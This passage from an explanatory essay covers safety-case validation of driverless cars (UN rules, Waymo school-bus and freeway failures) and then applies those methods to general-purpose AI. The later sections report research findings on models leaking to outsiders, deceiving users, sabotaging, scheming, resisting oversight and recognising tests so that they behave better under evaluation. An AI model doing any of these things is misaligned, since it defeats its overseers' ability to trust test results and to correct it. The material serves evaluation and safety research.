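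Combining the doubts into one figure is harder. If 100 independent sub-claims each had a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 37%. But real doubts are seldom independent, and some errors matter much more than others. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence as a research topic. In many cases the assessor simply judges whether each doubt has become insignificant.

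If the author misses a doubt, nobody can weigh it. One remedy is to have someone write a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues also held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters.

### UL 4600 and the UN rules

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. Bloomfield and colleagues group it with other approaches that set high-level objectives and let the developer choose how to demonstrate them. UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether particular claims in the case still hold.

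The UN rules bring this approach into government regulation. The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted them as two closely related texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185, which is still open to objections, is for countries that take part in the UN's system of vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries, including the United States, that belong to a separate agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each of these countries is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text, and must explain why in writing if it finds that it cannot. National authorities still issue the approvals, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes, so neither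 text automatically puts a car on the road.

The manufacturer has four main duties:

1. **Run a safety management system.** These are the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks over the whole life of the ADS. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the system must undergo an audit.
2. **Test in simulation, on tracks and on roads.** The manufacturer has to show that its test environments are credible. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.
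3. **Submit a safety case.** Authorities can check it with confirmatory tests of their own.
4. **Monitor the cars in service.** Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, describes the tiers of reporting in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The cars must also carry a data recorder.

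The rules leave much of the detail to a guidance document, which the forum's working party on automated vehicles submitted on 13 November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one proposal for the document would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of each collision during testing before approval and, if the ADS contributed, show that the final version deals with that cause. This requirement is useful because a developer could otherwise count each collision as one failure in a large sample and leave its cause unfixed.

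### Written arguments or fixed tests?

A fixed test lets different laboratories compare results and lets the public understand what a car passed. But developers who know the test can tune the car to pass it, and no single list of tests suits both a motorway truck and a taxi outside a school. The EU's 2022 rules require safety documentation as well as tests because automated driving systems are complex. A safety case can also cover software updates, remote staff and the developer's own procedures, which a track test cannot.

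The main objection to safety cases is that a company can write a persuasive document about an unsafe car. Consumer Reports supports much of the UN draft but warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA acts mainly after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports therefore wants independent experts to verify the case. It also argues that comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" needs objective criteria, because without them neither the manufacturer nor the regulator could establish whether a car complies.

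Some governments may want more detail than the UN texts provide. At the January 2026 session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said its national regulation builds on the global text and adds more detailed provisions. Switzerland also asked whether the requirements on assessors' competence would bind countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A receiving country may therefore depend on another country's assessment of a long technical argument.

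That reading becomes harder when one AI model performs the entire driving task, from camera images to decisions. A Japanese paper for the UN group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), warns that outsiders can see little of how the model decides, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and may struggle to find the cause of a crash. A requirement for root-cause analysis may therefore be hard to meet.

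Fixed tests and safety cases work better together than alone. A regulator could require every car to pass tests of basic legal duties, without telling the developer the details in advance, and use the safety case for everything else. Stopping for a school bus would be a good duty to test this way.

### School buses: a repair that did not hold

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 such passes since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still in the road.

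The cars had detected the buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's December recall filing, which explains that Waymo designed the software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that was yielding to a bus could calculate that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on. Two sensible rules together produced an illegal manoeuvre, which SOTIF calls an insufficiency of specification. The situation was known, but the software mishandled it. Even a staged test might have missed the flaw if the car had stopped where it did not seem to obstruct anyone.

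Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November. Its chief safety officer said the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). By 1 December, Austin had issued a 20th citation, which the school district said came after the update. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses, and Waymo refused, as CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported.

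A pass of a school bus on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB findings reported in Land Line, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may well be correct. But repairing the obstruction rule could not have prevented this pass, so the claim "the car stops for school buses" has to cover the remote staff as well as the software.

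In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true. The recalled software entered service on 20 August 2025, about 13 weeks before the update was complete, and the query came about 51 weeks after that. If the repair had changed nothing and the fleet had stayed the same size, about 80% of the incidents would have followed the update. A majority after the update therefore shows that the problem was not fixed when Waymo said it was, but not that the repair had no effect. Waymo's reply is fairly good evidence of later improvement,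 because Austin alone had issued 20 citations in about three and a half months, and the period without any citations included about five months of school. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, so some passes may have gone unrecorded.

### Freeways: the same incursion after a recall

Waymo had an early warning about road closures. In April 2024, one of its cars pulled over into a coned-off area by a Highway 101 on-ramp in San Francisco, and other Waymo cars and human drivers followed it in. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that six Waymo cars got stuck. The first car's only way out was the freeway, which Waymo did not let its cars use without a human driver at the time.

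Waymo began driverless freeway rides for the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026 its cars failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These flaws need different repairs, and a test of whether the car sees the cones would check only for the second.

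The cars began returning to freeways on 29 July, first in Phoenix. On 5 November three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways until it demonstrates effective corrective action. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard" to public safety, The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway service elsewhere and continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

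Incursions into construction zones are among the problems that a developer thought it had fixed. The new incursions came 14 weeks after the cars returned, whereas the first reported ones came about five months after freeway service began. The shorter interval is no evidence that the repair made incursions rarer, but Waymo may have driven more freeway miles in the second period, so a fair comparison needs the mileage for both. Consumer Reports asks for this kind of exposure data.

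The police roadblock was a known situation that the car mishandled. A British proposal for the UN guidance, dated April 2026, lists "not overtake" among the instructions that police and other road-safety agents may give an ADS, and notes that they may give this instruction with lights or sirens.

### Cruise and the blackout

Two other incidents fell outside the usual form of a scenario, which follows one car until it either avoids a collision or has one.

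On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and it was designed to move the car out of the traffic lane after such a collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

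Pulling over is reasonable after a minor scrape, but a crash can foreseeably trap a person under the car. Cruise therefore mishandled a known kind of situation, although the sequence leading to it was unusual. Many simulated tests would miss this failure because they end at the first contact. The adaptive stress tests at the pedestrian crossing, for example, ended each run at the collision. Testers can catch such failures by continuing each run until the car has stopped for good and counting any movement over a person as a separate failure.

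On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights over a large area, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late.

A procedure that works for one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose 800 cars each send a request for help once every ten hours, and each request takes an agent a minute. Two agents can easily handle the resulting 80 requests an hour. If a blackout causes each car to send a request every half hour, there are 1,600 requests an hour, enough to occupy 27 agents continuously. With only two agents, most of the fleet would soon be waiting for help. A safety case that treats the requests as independent will badly underestimate this risk.

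Waymo had a rule for dark traffic signals but had not adequately prepared for how many of its cars would meet them at the same time. A British paper for the UN group, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests developing requirements for how an ADS performs when it does not receive the remote support it expects. Such requirements would address the blackout but not the school-bus case, in which support arrived promptly but was wrong.

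### Why the injury rate stayed low

These failures are compatible with Waymo's low injury rates on surface streets. Most illegal passes of a school bus hurt nobody, because no child happens to be in the car's path. Austin and Atlanta schools reported 26 passes in autumn 2025, and Waymo reported no injuries from them. By the rule of three, 26 harmless passes are compatible with an injury in up to about 11% of such events. If the true rate were 1%, those passes would be expected to add 0.26 injury crashes to the seven involving pedestrians in Waymo's record, too few to notice in the statistics.

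Waymo's comparison leaves out the freeway failures because it excludes freeway miles. As with the imaginary Car A, the danger in both cases also falls on small groups the cars rarely encounter, here children leaving buses and people repairing roads.

Total crash counts can mislead in the opposite direction. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but its analysis of federal data showed that the crash rate per million miles was falling. The falling rate is a reason to expect fewer crashes per trip, but it does not reduce the danger to road workers when the cars fail to recognise a closure.

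### When to reopen a safety case

A developer has strong commercial reasons to treat an incident as isolated. The developer should therefore state in the safety case, before release, which observations would reopen the case.

The simplest trigger for reviewing a safety case is evidence that contradicts one of its claims. If one claim is that the car stops for school buses, an illegal pass contradicts it whether or not anyone is hurt. For claims that allow occasional failures, the developer can set a maximum failure rate and count both the failures and the encounters. Either way, the assessor reviews the claim, the evidence for it and every other claim that depends on the same evidence. For instance, a remote agent's mistake about a bus raises doubts about the agents' answers at traffic lights that are out.

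New kinds of situation need their own trigger, because existing claims may not cover them. Suppose the developer uses the driving log from before release to predict five new kinds per million miles. If the prediction is correct, the fleet has about a 3% chance of meeting ten or more in the next million. Ten would therefore be a reasonable threshold, causing a false alarm about once every two and a half years if the fleet drives a million miles a month. Crossing it suggests that the streets have changed or that the estimate of the unseen mass was too low, perhaps because of a heavy tail. The developer has to fix the list of kinds in advance, since merging them afterwards would lower the count.

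Near-crashes can give an earlier warning than crashes. The European Commission tested indicators of near-crashes on recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of UN documents. Following distance ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving 88% of the time, and time to collision 83%. Near-crashes were almost four times as common as crashes in these recordings, so counting them would measure a rate about twice as precisely over the same distance. The indicators are too crude to identify single events, because normal driving is so common that it would produce most of the alarms, but they are suited to showing whether danger is rising across the fleet.

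Distance measures would also miss a car that passes a school bus with nobody nearby. The developer needs to separately count broken rules, blocked roads and wrong answers from remote staff. The UN guidance could discourage this if it sets the reporting threshold too high. A reduction in safety margins is often the only sign of a problem before someone gets hurt, but one proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would delete references to an identified reduction from the explanation of which performance issues count as an unreasonable risk.

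A repair should reopen the case too, because it replaces tested software with software that nobody has tested in service. Replaying the original incident shows only that the car now handles that incident. Testers can vary the conditions around the cause to find out whether the repair generalises. For the school bus, they might change the bus's position, the light, the length of the wait, the traffic behind and whether the car appears to be obstructing anyone. They should also include a remote agent who gives the wrong answer.

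An independent team should withhold some variants from the engineers. If the repaired car passes all 200 variants the engineers worked with but only 270 of 300 withheld ones, the engineers have fitted the repair to their examples and left much of the underlying problem in place. If the car passes all 300, and the team drew them at random, the failure rate among such variants is below 1% at 95% confidence. The engineers also need to repeat older tests, since a car that now waits for every bus might obstruct an ambulance.

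The last check takes place on the road with a specialist behind the wheel. If the old software entered a closed lane at one construction zone in 2,000 (an illustrative figure), passing 6,000 zones without doing so would show at 95% confidence that the new software does better. Showing that it is ten times better would take 60,000 zones. A fleet passing 500 zones a day would need 12 days for the first test and four months for the second. How long to continue depends partly on the developer's record. Waymo's first measures against floods, illegal bus passes and freeway incursions were each followed by another event of the same kind, although the flood measure was only an interim one. An assessor therefore has little reason to start out 90% sure that Waymo's next fix will work.

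A developer can reopen the case without stopping the whole fleet. If the cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary streets, a complete shutdown would move passengers into more dangerous vehicles. California barred Waymo only from freeways, and the Austin schools asked it to stay away for about eight hours on school days. Such restrictions keep the cars away from the people at risk while the developer gathers evidence, and the rest of the service can continue.

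## Applying the method to general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, accepts almost any request a person can put into words. An *agent* is such a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out tasks over many steps. Anyone who releases a model or an agent has the same problem as the assessor of a driverless car, because users will soon bring it situations that no test contained. Some steps of vehicle validation apply almost unchanged, while others depend on facts about roads that have no counterpart in general-purpose AI.

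### Choosing a unit and a target

Vehicle engineers count harm per mile or per hour. The obvious unit is a query for a chatbot, and a task or an hour of operation for an agent. The rule of three works with any of these units. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A developer can run 3,000 short queries in an afternoon, so establishing a low bound takes much less time than it does on the road.

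The choice of unit changes what the bound means. Suppose tests show that an agent makes a harmful mistake in at most one step in 1,000, and a typical task takes 200 steps. If mistakes are independent, up to 18% of its tasks could still include at least one harmful mistake. A rate per hour is also hard to interpret, because a faster version of the same agent does more in each hour.

The larger difficulty is the scale of use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means a million failures daily. That may be tolerable for misspelt names but not for usable instructions for a poison. If a failure must not happen even once, the developer might want a 99% chance of no failures in a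 billion queries. The failure rate then has to be below 1 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing this requires 300 billion tests without a failure, which is 300 times the number of queries in the deployment.

An assessor of automated vehicles can at least start from the death rate for human driving. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) names the choice of a tolerable risk as one of two main obstacles to applying safety engineering methods to AI systems, because nobody can quantify their new kinds of failure as engineers do for conventional control systems. A developer could compare an AI pharmacy assistant's error rate with that of pharmacists, but no such comparison exists for a system that gives the same advice to millions of people in one day.

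### A domain for a system that accepts any request

Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed giving AI systems an operational design domain. She argues that without one, the number of possible applications makes the risk of a general model "intractable" to evaluate. Her comparison is with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. The proposed domain has five categories, applied here to an invented agent that handles refund requests for a shop:

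| Category | Some of Khlaaf's entries | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Health, law, finance, commerce | Retail refunds only |
| Users and agents | End user, data subject, human in the loop | Customers, and a clerk who approves payments |
| Vector | Input data, interface, deployment | The text of incoming emails, and the payment system |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language | Customers writing in a second language |
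| Assets | Money, data, computing power | The shop's bank account and its customers' addresses |

The assessor goes through combinations of these entries and asks what could go wrong in each. Counting only the main entries, Khlaaf's lists give 17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 combinations, or about 108,500. Limiting the analysis to one application leaves 6,384, which a team could sort through. The method identifies hazards but doesn't estimate their rates, as Khlaaf leaves likelihood outside the paper's scope.

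The usual objection is that a general-purpose product has no such boundary, since customers pay for it because it accepts any request. Khlaaf replies that a developer should carry out a separate assessment for each intended use. That works for the refund agent, but users of an open chatbot decide what to use it for, and someone may describe chest pain even if the terms of service ban medical advice.

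The boundary is also hard to monitor. A car can calculate when the sun will be low, but deciding whether a question is medical takes judgment about meaning, and a user can disguise the question as a scene in a novel. The ISO draft requires attributes that the system can be aware of, so many topic restrictions would make poor ODD limits by that standard.

Permissions work better, because ordinary software can enforce them outside the model. If the refund agent has no access to the payment system and can only draft refunds for the clerk to approve, no email can make it transfer money on its own. A developer can therefore define an agent's domain mainly by its permissions, and secondarily by what people may ask it. This protection is partial, because every useful permission can also allow harm, as when an agent that may send emails sends a fraudulent one.

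An agent at the edge of its domain also needs a minimal risk condition. Stopping to ask a person is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable, much as a car that stops in a fast lane is in danger.

The approach fits best where the law already ties obligations to a system's use. In *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, Stettinger applies the ODD and the behaviour competency to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Unlike an open chatbot, a system for sorting job applications has a purpose that its developer can write down.

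### Hazards in a system that works as intended

Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with *value alignment*, the aim of building AI whose goals and behaviour match human values. She treats alignment as a system requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. The SOTIF standard is based on the same observation, so its vocabulary is easy to apply to general-purpose AI.

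Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) placed models as agents inside fictional organisations, gave them routine work such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to disclose it to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. In SOTIF terms, the functional insufficiency is that the model responds partly to the kind of story it seems to be in, and the triggering condition is a set of files that reads like a scandal.

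Khlaaf warns against hardware methods that assume random failures, because software failures are systematic: they have a cause in the design and recur until someone removes it. This is a good reason to look for causes as well as count failures, but failure rates are still meaningful. Car A's inability to detect children in low sun is entirely systematic, yet the car has a failure rate because nobody controls when children and low sun occur together.

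### Automated auditors

Testers of language models also start by describing scenarios in words. In Petri, an open-source tool, a researcher writes a *seed instruction* of a few sentences. In one seed, the tester poses as a partner in a wealth management firm, asks for portfolio recommendations, and plants a file about the firm's plan to update the AI the next day to favour high-risk investments.

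Petri then runs a conversation between an auditor model and the target, which is the model under test. The auditor plays the user and invents the output of any tools. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, much as path-planning methods for cars reuse partial runs. A judge model scores the finished conversation on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.

For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds against 14 models and found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to subvert oversight. Five models each served as auditor and judge, which produced 2,775 scores for each target. These scores are far from independent because they all come from the same 111 situations. Even if the researchers had drawn those situations at random and a target had handled every one correctly, its failure rate in similar situations could still be as high as 2.7% by the rule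 of three.

Auditors can also produce uninformative failures. Anthropic reports that early versions sometimes badgered the target into behaviour that matters only if it arises naturally, much like a simulated collision in which a pedestrian walks into a stationary car. Other versions gave up after one refusal. Anthropic reduced both problems by rewriting the auditor's instructions but describes the balance between them as imperfect.

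The wealth management seed goes straight from a written description to a test run. Nobody has turned it into a logical scenario with named parameters and ranges, so a tester cannot calculate coverage or say how close a passed test came to a failure. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds, but there is still no defined total set of situations against which to measure their coverage.

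Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool for measuring one chosen behaviour. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour and explains what would count as an instance of it.
2. A model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. A model plays the user and the tools in each scenario while the target responds.
4. A judge scores each run from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour.

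The *elicitation rate* is the share of runs that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction, in 16 models. They generated three suites of 100 runs for each model and behaviour.

They also tested the tool on known faults, which is the right check for any search that may find nothing. They gave models hidden instructions to show ten different quirks and compared them with the unmodified models. The tool distinguished modified from unmodified models for nine of the quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the transcripts showed that the unmodified model already promoted itself about as much. The best judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86, though on only 40 transcripts.

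The results depend heavily on which model plays the user. For one quirk, the gap between the modified and unmodified models was about six points with most models as the user, but one point with GPT-5. A low score may therefore mean that the model playing the user was bad at eliciting the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true prevalence of these behaviours. An elicitation rate is the share of staged conversations in which a behaviour appeared, so it does not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The same limit applies to the search of Baidu's driving software, in which 2.5% of runs were hazardous.

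Comparisons between models are more reliable, because each target gets the same seeds. They are also more credible coming from an outside body than from a competitor. Mitchell (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, that Anthropic had handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute already uses Petri to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

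### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Importance sampling can turn staged failures into a failure rate if someone knows the exposure distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried it on language models with one, two and four layers, a setting small enough to check the answers. Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. They drew each input token independently from a stated distribution, such as fragments of Python code, and estimated how often the model would choose one particular token next.

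For each model and each of eight distributions, they selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, drawing inputs that push the model towards the target token. The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary inputs instead of looking for failures. It records the numbers inside the model just before the model chooses a token, and calculates how often such numbers would fall in the region that produces the target token. The better version splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent.

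Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. We can estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the function as random, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible. A search would also fail on a model that misbehaves only after a secret password, which is a good reason to keep developing methods that examine the model's internals.

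*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses a weakness in that comparison. Some methods often returned estimates of exactly zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted the outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An assessor could not make this adjustment, because the true probabilities are what the assessor is trying to estimate. The paper therefore proposes a scoring rule that can handle zeros and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

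The new estimator approaches the rare event in stages. At each stage, it discards the internal states that fall below a threshold and generates new ones near those that remain. If one state in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, the method can estimate a probability of one in a million with six thresholds, although no stage involves a probability below one in ten.

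When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the best earlier activation method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. The earlier method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone assessing a catastrophic failure may well prefer.

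None of this yet gives a usable rate for a commercial product. The experiments cover small models, and a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. The failures that matter usually involve long passages of text or many actions. Real prompts also do not consist of independently drawn tokens.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones and colleagues ask how bad the worst query to a commercial model will be in a much larger deployment. For each query they define an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request in almost every response but comply once in 10,000. A pass/fail test would record a refusal, but the elicitation probability shows how close the query came to succeeding, much as a robustness score shows how close a car came to failing.

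Let *p(n)* be the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues find that −ln *p(n)* roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *p(n)* by roughly the same factor. They fit the law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extrapolate to larger *n*.

In an illustrative case, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 6 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1.2 in 10,000. The values of −ln *p* are 12 and 9, so the factor is 0.75. Two more tenfold steps give 9 × 0.75² ≈ 5.1 for 100,000 queries, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6%. The developer can therefore estimate, without having seen any successes, that the worst query in a deployment of that size may succeed about once in 160 attempts.

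Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all their settings for this measure. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time.

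The total risk can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. An assessor who looks only for reliable jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, would miss this risk.

The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which was true in these experiments because a language model generated both. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts against attackers who adapt to the model. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. A service with a billion queries a day receives about 11,000 times as many queries daily as their largest deployment of 90,000. A power law fitted to the ten worst queries of a thousand may fail long before that scale.

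The method also forecasts only behaviours that somebody has named. To estimate how often new kinds of use will appear, a developer can apply the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass to conversation logs, which are far larger than most driving logs. As with cars, the result depends on how the developer sorts the log into categories, and a new capability can lead to uses that the old log did not contain.

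### What a proof could cover

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending formal guarantees to AI in general. Its framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

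The following-distance proof has the same structure. Its world model consists of a few equations of motion with limits on braking, its specification is that the car does not hit the vehicle in front, and its proof is by induction. For a general-purpose agent, the world model and specification are much harder to write. A world model for an agent that answers email would have to predict how people react to what they read. The specification would have to define manipulation precisely enough for a machine to check for it.

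Khlaaf had already raised a further difficulty in 2023. Formal methods assume that a system's design determines what it does, but a machine-learning model's design determines only how it learns, not what it learns. Supporters can reply that the proof need not cover the model itself. Just as a simple controller can take over from a neural planner, a small program can check each action an agent proposes and block any that break a rule.

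Such guards can support useful proofs today. An engineer can prove that a payment gate never releases more than £100 a day, whatever the model outputs, provided that all payments go through the gate and nobody can alter it. The proof does not cover an agent that persuades a clerk to make the payment from another account. The objection that nobody can prove safety in an open world is much stronger for harms that depend on human decisions than it was for a kangaroo, because an engineer can at least put an upper limit on a kangaroo's speed.

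### Release and monitoring

Safety cases need the least adaptation, because claims, evidence and recorded doubts are not specific to driving. The triggers for reopening a case also apply to AI. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use, which could warn of a coming failure as near-crashes do for a vehicle fleet. A developer also has to repeat the tests when the model changes. Anthropic has included Petri in the assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

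### Where the comparison weakens

The exposure distribution is the first thing missing. Traffic researchers can record roads and count how often children step into the road, but each group that tests language models tends to invent its own mix of situations. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic calls the share of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour "largely arbitrary". Gupta and colleagues found that changing the model that wrote political questions changed how slanted the questions were. For established uses, a provider can estimate exposure from its own logs, but outside assessors rarely have them.

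Some users also look for failures deliberately, whereas a child in the road does not search for the angle of sunlight that blinds a car. If one prompt in a billion defeats a model's safeguards, a random sample of ordinary queries will almost never include it, but an attacker who finds it can publish it for thousands of people to use. A low average failure rate is little protection against such users. The developer needs something closer to a claim that the model is safe in every situation, which sampling cannot establish.

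A chatbot's inputs are easier to simulate than a car's, but the responses to its actions are harder. A tester can reproduce text exactly, whereas a simulated camera image always differs somewhat from a real one. But engineers can model braking with equations and check them on a track, and no equations describe how a user, a colleague or a company will respond over a long conversation. In Petri, another language model, called the auditor, supplies those responses. Early auditors gave the model under test tools with vague names and no plausible function, which made the simulation unrealistic, roughly as missing kerbs would in a simulated street.

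Testers also disagree about what counts as a pass. In driving, everyone agrees that hitting a child is bad, even if people may argue about how fast a careful driver would approach a school. But Anthropic calls misaligned behaviour "inherently subjective and context dependent" and expects reasonable people to disagree about it. An agent that reports its employer's fraud to the authorities might pass one assessor's test and fail another's. The elicitation rate therefore depends on who is assessing the behaviour, and performing more runs doesn't resolve the disagreement.

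Every car in a driverless fleet runs the same software, so one difficulty can recur hundreds of times, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Copies of a general-purpose model are used in hospitals, banks and software companies at the same time, and a fault can reach all of them within hours. Because the copies' failures are correlated, a forecast that treats each conversation as independent may predict the average number of failures correctly but badly underestimate how many occur on the worst day.

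The harm from a car crash is also limited to the people in and around a few vehicles, but nobody can set a similar limit for an AI agent with access to the systems of many organisations. The rare failure that accounts for most of the expected harm can therefore be far worse than any on the road, and a test log will probably not contain it.

### When the system recognises the test

Being on a test track does not usually change how hard a car brakes. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to recognise the tests. Many capable language models can recognise tests without being programmed to, and may behave differently when they do, so their test results may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

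OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports measurements from September 2025, made with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation unrelated to Baidu's Apollo software. *Scheming* means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests, which would distort the results.

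A short calculation shows how large that distortion could be. Let *s* be the share of tests that the model recognises, *c_r* its rate of covert action in those, and *c_u* its rate in the others. The measured rate is

*c = s·c_r + (1 − s)·c_u*

Suppose, for illustration, that the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, a measured rate of 0.4% means a rate of 0.8% in the tests it does not recognise. If it recognises 90%, that rate is 4%, and at 97% it is about 13%, the same as before the training. Recognition would have to rise from almost nothing to 97% to explain the whole improvement in o3, so it more plausibly explains part of the improvement. An assessor who does not know *s* cannot tell how much it explains, and more tests of the same kind would only measure *c* more precisely.

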